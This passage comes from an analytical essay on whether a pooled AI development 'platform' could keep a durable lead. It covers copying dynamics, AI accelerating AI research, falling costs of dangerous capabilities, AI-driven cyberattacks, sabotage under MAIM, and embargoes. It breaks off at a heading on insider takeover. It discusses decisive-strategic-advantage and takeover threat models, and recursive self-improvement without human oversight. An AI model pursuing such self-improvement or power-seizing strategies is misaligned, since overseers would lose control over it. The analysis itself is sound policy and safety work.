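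The record also comes from a period when no leader paused. If the platform paused for six months and a rival seven months behind kept up its pace, the platform would restart one month ahead. A rival four months behind would take the lead two months before the pause ended. In practice the rival would probably slow down as it drew level, because it would have no newer models to copy or distil. It would slow less if more of its earlier progress had been its own.

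## Will AI that improves AI make the lead permanent?

People did most of the research behind the lags in the previous section, but AI systems are now taking over some of that work. A leader's advantage could therefore reinforce itself, because whoever had the best AI would also have the best AI for doing research. Premise 5, that capability accumulates and the platform's lead therefore lasts or grows, depends mostly on this possibility.

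### Growth that feeds on itself

If the platform and an outsider grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. Suppose the platform's capability is 1, the outsider's is 0.8, and both grow by 10 per cent a year. After 50 years each will be over a hundred times as capable as it was, and the platform will still be 1.25 times as capable as the outsider.

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, uses a different formula for economies in which AI does the work:

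Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If Y stands for AI capability and k is 0.1, the platform starts out growing at 10 per cent a year and the outsider at 8 per cent.

| Year | Platform | Outsider | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
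| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 2.5 years |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 2.5 years |

The ratio grows rapidly while the time lag stays the same, because both sides are climbing the same curve and the outsider is 2.5 years further back on it, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway ramp. Self-feeding growth makes a given lead in time worth much more, but doesn't lengthen it.

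The formula also gives the platform infinite capability in year 10, so something has to stop the growth before then. If neither side can get past 100, the platform reaches that limit in year 9.9 and the outsider in year 12.4. In between, the platform is up to 26 times as capable as the outsider, and afterwards the two are equal. A lead like this becomes permanent only if the platform uses those 2.5 years to do something the outsider can't undo.

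Growth might also accelerate less than this. The exponent β from the earlier tables limits how much progress extra research produces, and each advance may make the next one harder to find. If h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the amount of research AI can do rises in line with its capability, Y, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(β − h). Davidson's formula is the case where β − h equals 1. With β at 0.5 and h at 0.3, each doubling of capability makes growth only 15 per cent faster. With h at 0.7, each doubling makes growth 13 per cent slower, and the outsider gradually narrows the leader's proportional lead without copying anything.

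AI systems that do research also need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. However fast they think, they still have to wait for one experiment to finish before planning the next.

### Adding copying

So far nobody has copied anybody. Let x be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio, so that x is 0 when the two sides are level. Then a simple model of a leader and a follower is:

dx/dt = gL − gF − φx

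The leader grows at rate gL through its own research, and the follower grows at rate gF through its own. The last term represents copying. The further behind the follower is, the more there is for it to copy, and φ is how fast it copies.

The gap widens until copying offsets the leader's faster research, and settles at x = (gL − gF)/φ. If gL is 1, gF is 0.5 and φ is 1 per year, the gap settles at 0.5, which makes the leader about 1.65 times as capable as the follower. At its growth rate of 1 per year, the leader covers a gap of 0.5 in six months, so the follower is six months behind. If better secrecy halves φ, the lag doubles to a year.

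In general the lag is (1 − gF/gL)/φ years. A follower that did no research of its own would still be copying, so it would be only 1/φ years behind. In this model, then, the platform's lead can't exceed 1/φ years while φ stays above zero, however large its advantage in chips and talent.

In the same model, if the platform pauses while the follower keeps researching and copying, the follower catches up after ln(gL/gF)/φ years. The table applies both formulas to an American platform with 72 per cent of the world's inputs, using the square-root rule for research speed.

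| Copying speed φ, per year | Lag of a united 28% rival | Lag of a 10% rival | Pause before the 28% rival draws level | Pause before the 10% rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.8 months | 5.9 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 7.5 months | 5.7 months | 11.8 months |
| 0.5 | 9.0 months | 15.1 months | 11.3 months | 23.7 months |

With φ at 1, the rival with 10 per cent is 7.5 months behind, which is close to the lags that testers have measured for Chinese models. The current speed of copying may therefore be close to φ = 1, though other combinations of numbers would fit as well. A platform that kept today's level of secrecy could pause for six months and stay comfortably ahead of the smaller rival, but its lead over the united rival would be slightly too short. Halving φ would let it pause for six months and stay ahead of both.

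If φ fell to zero, the lag would never settle and would grow every year, as in the earlier estimates that left out copying.

Self-feeding growth changes this result once it is fast enough. If both sides are equally good at research and the gap between them is small, the gap closes while (β − h) times the growth rate is below φ and widens once it is above. With Davidson's formula and φ at 1, the gap starts to widen when capability is multiplying by about 2.7 a year. If β − h is only 0.2, the growth rate must be five times as high before the gap widens, and by then copying may have removed most of the lead.

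The model is very crude. It leaves out luck, so a follower with slower research can never pass the leader through one great discovery. It also leaves out theft, which could reduce x to zero overnight. And it treats φ as fixed, when φ depends on how many chips the follower has to put copied ideas to use, how much the leader sells, and perhaps the gap itself, since a follower that is too far behind may not understand the leader's work.

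### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Davidson builds his case one objection at a time and says he holds his conclusions lightly. He writes about national economies, so his argument has to be adapted somewhat before it applies to a platform.

He first argues that if bigger economies grow faster and nobody trades or copies, the biggest will eventually produce almost everything. But countries do trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters instead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it went alone, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest.

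Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent. The share itself can't rise eightfold because it is already a quarter.) China might do it instead if advanced AI needed a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

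The American platform passes this test with 72 per cent of compute. The five largest American labs would fail it because together they had 38 per cent at the end of 2025, but they could still outgrow outsiders who stayed divided.

No country is self-sufficient, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of the best chips. Davidson answers that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If output fell to a third of its former level everywhere, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. Economies that double every year would recover from that fall in about 19 months. A leader could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get trade deals that preserved its advantage.

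That reply works less well for a platform whose essential suppliers are separate companies. ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and sell to the runner-up instead.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that rivals could copy the leader. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with thinking time, and he thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign buyers can take a chip or a robot apart. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. He imagines American AI teaching German workers in German factories to build better robots, which would leave Germany with the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them.

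A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, or the United States and its allies making it against authoritarian countries by extending the export controls on chips. He is unsure whether copying would stop an American bloc from reaching 90 per cent of world output.

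Even success on that scale might not last, because everyone else would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that a leader could avoid this by seizing new resources while it was ahead, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of the economy might take 90 per cent of the solar system and keep it. The nearest equivalent for a platform would be to use a temporary lead to buy up the supply of chips or get a permanent ban on competitors.

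### Could one company do it?

An appendix to Davidson's essay considers a single company, which is a closer match for the platform. The company starts by gaining a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its rivals do and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals.

The company then has to turn thinking into physical power before anyone else catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines. Davidson assumes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If its factories could build copies of themselves every month, its capital would double nine times and reach $512 trillion. He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would make the same growth take nine years.

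He later added that the company would probably start with much better AI than that. It might first go through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software using the chips it already has. He now finds the scenario more plausible than he did, but still unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

Davidson expects copying to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse sales that would help its rivals. How much of this advantage the platform would share depends on how it is organized. If its members sold products separately, as Forethought's proposal for one central project and many private sellers would allow, the platform would have the same problem as a country.

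### Would copying speed up too?

Commenters on the essay replied that Davidson had overestimated copying. He accepted their point that leaks and spying would mostly stop once AIs did the research, but thought spies account for a small part of copying. Companies learn more from what their rivals sell and announce, and replacing researchers with AIs doesn't stop that.

The commenters also argued that copying would be too slow. People take months to dissect a new product, work out how it works, and set up a factory to make something similar. If the leader's research becomes 100 times as fast and the engineers studying its products are still human, whatever they copy will be long out of date. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying just as much as inventing, because copying is the same kind of work with extra clues.

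Both are right about different followers. In the example above, the follower is six months behind and the leader is 1.65 times as capable. If everyone's own research and the follower's copying both become ten times as fast, the ratio stays at 1.65 and the lag shrinks to 18 days. If only research speeds up, the lag stays at six months, but the leader becomes almost 150 times as capable as the follower. A follower with nearly equal AI would be close to the first case, and one with only human engineers would be in the second. Chinese developers, who have good models of their own, would fall somewhere in between.

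This disagreement goes back to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Many people had come to think that AI progress would be spread across many companies and several years, without one project suddenly leaping ahead of the world. Kokotajlo argued that somebody might still become able to take over the world in this more gradual scenario, called a "soft takeoff". He pictured it as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

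In the later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he starts from military history. For most of history, a 30-year lead in technology was not enough to dominate everyone else, but after the industrial revolution it plausibly was. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage, and companies today quite often have leads that long. He also thought secrets would be easier to keep, because an AI company would have to protect only one organisation for a few years, whereas a nineteenth-century thief had decades and a whole economy to steal from.

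Kokotajlo stopped claiming that such a lead would probably last after he saw that leads measured in time tend to shrink when everyone speeds up. He estimated that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff could be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. But that applies when most of the leader's progress comes from discoveries anyone can use. He still thought that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably be enough for a corporation, and the platform is meant to do much more.

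Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with the 2019 argument. He accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think a company could do the same, because if it kept its inventions to itself, it would lose the income from selling them, and its competitors would spend that income on more research. To have more compute than everyone else combined, it would need such a large share of the world's spending that it would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

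A platform that pooled most of the world's AI effort would be that kind of coalition, so Christiano's objection counts for it and against the rich outsider. The point about income is harder for the platform, because premise 4 requires it to keep its best work private. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 the article covers. That revenue pays for chips, so a secretive platform would need governments to replace it, presumably by taxing an economy that was getting rich on older AI, or would have to sell models that were good enough to earn money but not good enough to be worth copying.

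### How much AI is speeding up research

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the public hasn't seen.

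Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Research also involves deciding which problem to work on, and progress there could be slower.

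Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it. METR adds that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) That analysis would have been the best available evidence on whether growth will keep producing further growth.

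In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

People who use AI at work report similar gains. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. They thought they were working three times as fast, but much of the extra work was presumably worth less. People often misjudge their own productivity, and METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large.

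OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence, the perplexity of its models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Models learn to predict text during pretraining, before developers teach them to reason or hold a conversation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures in November in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki did it anyway because he wanted developers to have a shared measure for deciding when to slow down.

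Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

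That looks like the start of an explosion, but it could have a more ordinary cause. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI solved an old problem, used up a backlog of ordinary human ideas, and then scaled up quickly with chips it already had. Progress would slow again when the backlog ran out.

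A model's capability also depends on more than pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, as they appear to be, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

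The overall capability indexes don't show a sevenfold jump either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could keep an improvement in pretraining from showing up in the indexes.

### One lab pulling away, or several speeding up?

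METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show that Anthropic was pulling ahead of other developers. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the companies' progress on the Epoch index. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it then led for a while. Anthropic's progress didn't change at that time but became about twice as fast in late 2025, and it caught up and took the lead. Each company's pace has doubled once. The frontier isn't moving four times as fast as in early 2024,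 as it should be if AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first.

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Work by Epoch AI gives the idea some support. Three of its four measures of capability sped up at around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which is not what companies had been training their models to do.

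Mowshowitz disagrees. He accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise steady progress. But he thinks the internal models rule that out, because adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That increase is small compared with METR's margin of error. nostalgebraist's explanation also fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025, although METR attributes the pace since then mostly to AI.

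A single doubling of research speed and a continuing acceleration have very different consequences for premise 5. If one lab's research becomes twice as fast and its follower's doesn't change, the follower's lag in the earlier example grows from six months to nine and then stops growing. If the follower gets the same doubling a year later, as Anthropic apparently did, the lag falls back towards six. For the lead to grow without limit, the leader would have to keep speeding up in ways that its followers couldn't match.

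The 2026 evidence fits several labs speeding up at different times much better than one lab pulling away. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published their pretraining curves, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the loss falling at both companies. Leads were just as brief among models without reasoning. According to Epoch AI, the best score for such a model went from OpenAI to Anthropic, then Google, then Anthropic again and Google again between May and December 2024. The gaps were only a point or two, so some of these changes may be noise.

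Revenue is the only measure on which one lab has clearly been pulling away. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold. Money buys chips, so a difference that large would eventually affect research too, but no company can grow 10-fold a year for long.

A platform would contain all of these labs, so they would compete inside it. Premise 5 depends on whether a speed-up also reaches the developers left outside. The last big speed-up did, since DeepSeek copied the idea behind o1 in four months with a fraction of the compute. Automated research may be harder to copy, because it requires enough chips to run huge numbers of AI researchers. But anyone can buy AI assistance while the leading companies sell it, as the workers in METR's survey did. If a platform kept its best models to itself, it would speed up only its own research.

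The platform might not use that advantage. It is meant to develop AI carefully, and handing research over to AI is one of the things that worries people most. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Premise 5 depends on AI improving AI, which a cautious platform would restrict.

Under the square-root rule, a platform that used no AI in its research would advance 1.6 times as fast as a united rival with 28 per cent of the world's inputs, and 2.7 times as fast as a rival with 10 per cent. If METR is right about the 1.9-fold speed-up and the 80 per cent, AI help alone already makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A speed-up of that size would let the united rival overtake the platform, but would not be enough for the smaller rival. No platform is likely to give up AI help altogether,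 but the more it restricts AI-run research, the more its lead depends on owning the chips.

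## What could outsiders do without overtaking the platform?

Even if the platform stayed ahead for decades, that would make the world safe only if outsiders who can't overtake it also can't cause a catastrophe (step 6). A small group might do great harm with AI that is old by the platform's standards. A rival state might damage the platform instead of trying to pass it, and an insider might take it over.

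### When could other people afford a dangerous capability?

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who each spend a fixed amount on training. The large investor is the first to train a model with a dangerous capability, X. Later the company can afford to train one too, and eventually so can the individual (the access effect). By then, the large investor has a model with a second dangerous capability, Y (the performance effect). So even if the platform developed every capability first, X could still spread to more people every year. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same two effects for AI that needs less data.

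Suppose the platform first trains a model with capability X on January 1, 2027, for $100 million, and the cost then falls threefold a year. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell about that fast. Training the original cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. After t years, training a model with X costs $100 million / 3^t, so someone with B dollars to spend has to wait ln($100 million / B) / ln 3 years.

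| Who | Budget | If the cost falls threefold a year | If only the chips get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state | $30 million | February 2028 | June 2030 |
| A firm | $1 million | March 2031 | April 2040 |
| An individual | $10,000 | May 2035 | July 2053 |

A large state could pay the full $100 million immediately if it knew how to build the model.

The last column shows the most a closed platform could gain by keeping its algorithms secret, if outsiders never improved their own and benefited only from cheaper chips. Chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two years, so secrecy would delay the individual by 18 years. Outsiders do make discoveries, though, so the real dates would probably fall between the two columns. They would be much earlier if somebody stole or published the weights.

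The performance effect is just as large. In May 2035, when the individual can first afford X, the platform could buy the equivalent of 10,000 of the original training runs for $100 million.

However, the platform might not discover every danger first. Pilz and colleagues note that DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold needed about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. At GPT-3's price per operation, that compute would have cost a few thousand dollars. If a small, specialised model like this could help someone make a weapon, a university group might build it before the platform started looking for it.

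### Using the head start to build defences

In the example, the platform has 13 months to prepare before the small state gets X, and more than eight years before the individual does. What it can do with that time depends on the kind of attack.

Software is the most hopeful case. In early 2026 Anthropic let Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it was withholding from the public. The next Firefox release fixed 271 security flaws found this way. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives part of the credit to the company's engineers, who had become much better at directing the models and filtering out false alarms.

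A model of a given strength can find only a limited number of flaws in a program. If defenders with a stronger model find and fix those flaws first, attackers who get the weaker model six months later will have few left to use. Attackers could stay six months behind indefinitely and gain little from the models they get.

But the defenders need access to the stronger model. Thousands of companies and volunteers write the software the world depends on, and the platform would have to let many of them use its best systems, or find the flaws itself and tell them. Sharing its systems would make the platform less closed. If it reported the flaws instead, outsiders would have to trust a secretive organisation that knows how to break into their computers.

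### Why some attacks stay cheaper than defence

Finding a flaw first doesn't help people who haven't installed the fix. A published fix can help attackers, because it draws attention to the flaw. Firefox's developers work in public, so their fixes are visible before users receive them. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

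Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted model had already shown a similar skill. The tests differed, so they don't give an exact lag, but defenders seem to have had only a few months between the first warning and the arrival of an open-weight model that could do much the same.

Many organisations can't move that fast. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. One security firm saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. Companies often have good reasons to wait, since a fix can crash other systems and may require a shutdown to install.

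Developers of open-weight models can delay releasing the weights to give defenders more time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. Two weeks is a third of the time a typical company takes to fix a critical flaw.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues more generally that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He reasons that AI agents do well when success is clear, and an attack either works or fails, whereas defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked. Attackers also lose little when they fail, but a defender's mistake can shut down the system they are protecting, so a person has to approve each defensive step. Chismon thinks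 defenders will eventually be able to hand more over to AI, but nobody has yet worked out how to do that safely.

A platform with a long lead might solve this problem. It would have stronger models and more time to test them, and Chismon's argument is about current tools.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Finding the cure may not be the slow part either. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators authorised it only in December, after large trials. A much better AI could have shortened the design stage by a few days, but it would have had to speed up the trials and manufacturing to save months.

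The platform could still use its head start to prepare for pandemics in general. It could warn governments which kinds of attack would soon become easier, so they could stockpile masks, improve ventilation and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Most of this work needs money and political support more than better AI, and governments might not act on a warning about a weapon nobody had built yet.

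### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Until recently there was little evidence that cheap AI had made attacks more common. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

By late November that had changed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software, much of it written for companies to test their own security, with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI issued its own warning on December 5. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that hackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide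 since at least October, and that another American agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

These attackers used open-weight models that were months behind the best American ones, so the attacks are direct evidence that outsiders can do harm without the most advanced AI.

They are much weaker evidence that outsiders can cause a catastrophe. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting only familiar kinds of weakness, but finding them faster and more cheaply. It said that ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The automated tools are also currently easy to detect because they make so many attempts, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

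This is good news for the world, but it gives little support to step 6. Organisations can stop most of these attacks without a stronger AI by keeping their software up to date and requiring more than a password to log in. The platform's lead does little to protect those that do neither.

Stopping nearly every attack may also not be enough when attackers can easily make many attempts. Suppose good practice stops 99 per cent of attacks, and an attacker tries 500 organisations. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. Society can tolerate the theft of one company's customer records, but an engineered pathogen released in a single successful attack could spread to everybody.

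Future attacks may also be worse than the autumn's. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built for testing hacking skills, even though its designers had not planted a flaw in it. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, anyone could download a model that good by the summer of 2027. The NCSC wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

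### Sabotaging the leader

A rival state could also try to slow the platform down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any country making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to do this. A country whose rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task, has two reasons not to wait. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may be in danger if it loses control.

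Hendrycks and colleagues expect the result to be "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. Under MAIM, no country tries to build superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that gets too close. The sabotage might start with spying and secret interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to missiles. Rivals could also threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

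This is a serious problem for the platform, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack projects that seek an AI monopoly. They oppose a national effort to monopolise superintelligence partly because it assumes that other countries would not try to stop it.

Sabotage could remove the platform's lead by forcing it to pause, even if the platform survived. In the copying model from the previous section, at today's copying speed, a complete stoppage of about six months would let a united rival with 28 per cent of the world's inputs draw level. A rival with 10 per cent would need a stoppage of almost a year. So an outsider that couldn't win a fair race might still overtake the platform after a successful attack.

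Past sabotage has caused delays of about that length. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Germany's wartime nuclear research and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant that made heavy water for German physicists, but it was working again within months. The Stuxnet computer worm ruined about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to two years. Such delays made little difference to nuclear programmes that took many years, but they would matter far more in a race where the follower is seven months behind.

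Pooling could make the platform an easier target, since a single intruder might reach research that five separate companies would have stored in five places. The platform could reduce this risk by dividing its work between sites that don't share networks. If it had the best hacking AI, it could also sabotage its rivals, probably more effectively than they could sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a mutual threat of sabotage, and if both sides carried it out, everyone could slow down while the platform kept its lead.

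Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the plan assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show that somebody inside has found a much better algorithm. A closed platform would make this worse, because the secrecy that protects its lead would also keep rivals from seeing that it was still far from anything dangerous, and they might attack too early.

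The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* looks at what would have to change for MAIM to work as deterrence. Such threats depend on a rival detecting dangerous progress early enough that stopping the project would still prevent superintelligence. If the most important steps happened quickly and on chips the platform already had, a rival might find out too late.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different problem. If AI made the platform's computers very hard to hack, rivals could no longer interfere quietly and could threaten the platform only with a missile attack. Better defences would then increase the danger of war.

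*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommended it, and that MAIM is a way to make those threats less dangerous. That seems right as a prediction about rivals' motives, and the critics mostly don't dispute it. They have shown that the threats might fail to keep the peace, but that would not make the platform any safer, since it would be the main target.

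### Embargoes and preventive war

Rivals could also refuse to trade. An embargo on new chips would hurt the platform as quickly as export controls hurt China. If an American platform had 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and could buy no more chips, its share would fall to 29 per cent within a year if the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

Nobody is in a good position to impose that embargo. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to act together against the United States, which they rely on for defence and whose companies design most AI chips and make many of the machines that chip factories use. The threat would be more realistic against a platform that didn't include the United States.

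China could withhold materials instead. It refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets in precision machinery, among other things. In October 2025 it said it would decide case by case whether to allow rare-earth exports for making advanced chips. It suspended the rules a few weeks later as part of a trade truce with the United States. So the threat was serious enough to bargain with, though it would weaken if other countries built their own refineries.

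A blockade of Taiwan would do more damage. It would stop most new AI chips from reaching anyone, so the platform would keep its share of the world's compute but could hardly grow. A country that expected to lose the race might prefer a blockade, even if it suffered more than the platform did.

The most extreme option is preventive war, in which a country attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. They decided not to, and China tested one in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither China nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas an attack on an American platform would risk nuclear retaliation.

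James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would also make the platform's lead less frightening. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he doubts that AGI could make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon at once, without having tested the plan, while the defender used decoys and moved its missiles unpredictably. If Fearon is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from invasion, so it would have less reason to start a war to avoid falling behind.

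But China's leaders would have to believe this. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, even if they are wrong. Brundage adds that a state which believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack. The platform could protect and hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, its government could threaten to retaliate, or it could offer rivals something that made peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Offering rivals access to technology would resemble the contribution rewards in premise 2 and might be the safest of the three, but it would also help them catch up.

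Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI. She would reduce the danger by making the race faster and more open. The platform is meant to be slow and closed, which would prolong the uncertainty. It could compensate by letting rivals inspect its safety measures and the size of its training runs without showing them its algorithms, although they might suspect it of hiding something else.

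### Taking over the platform from inside

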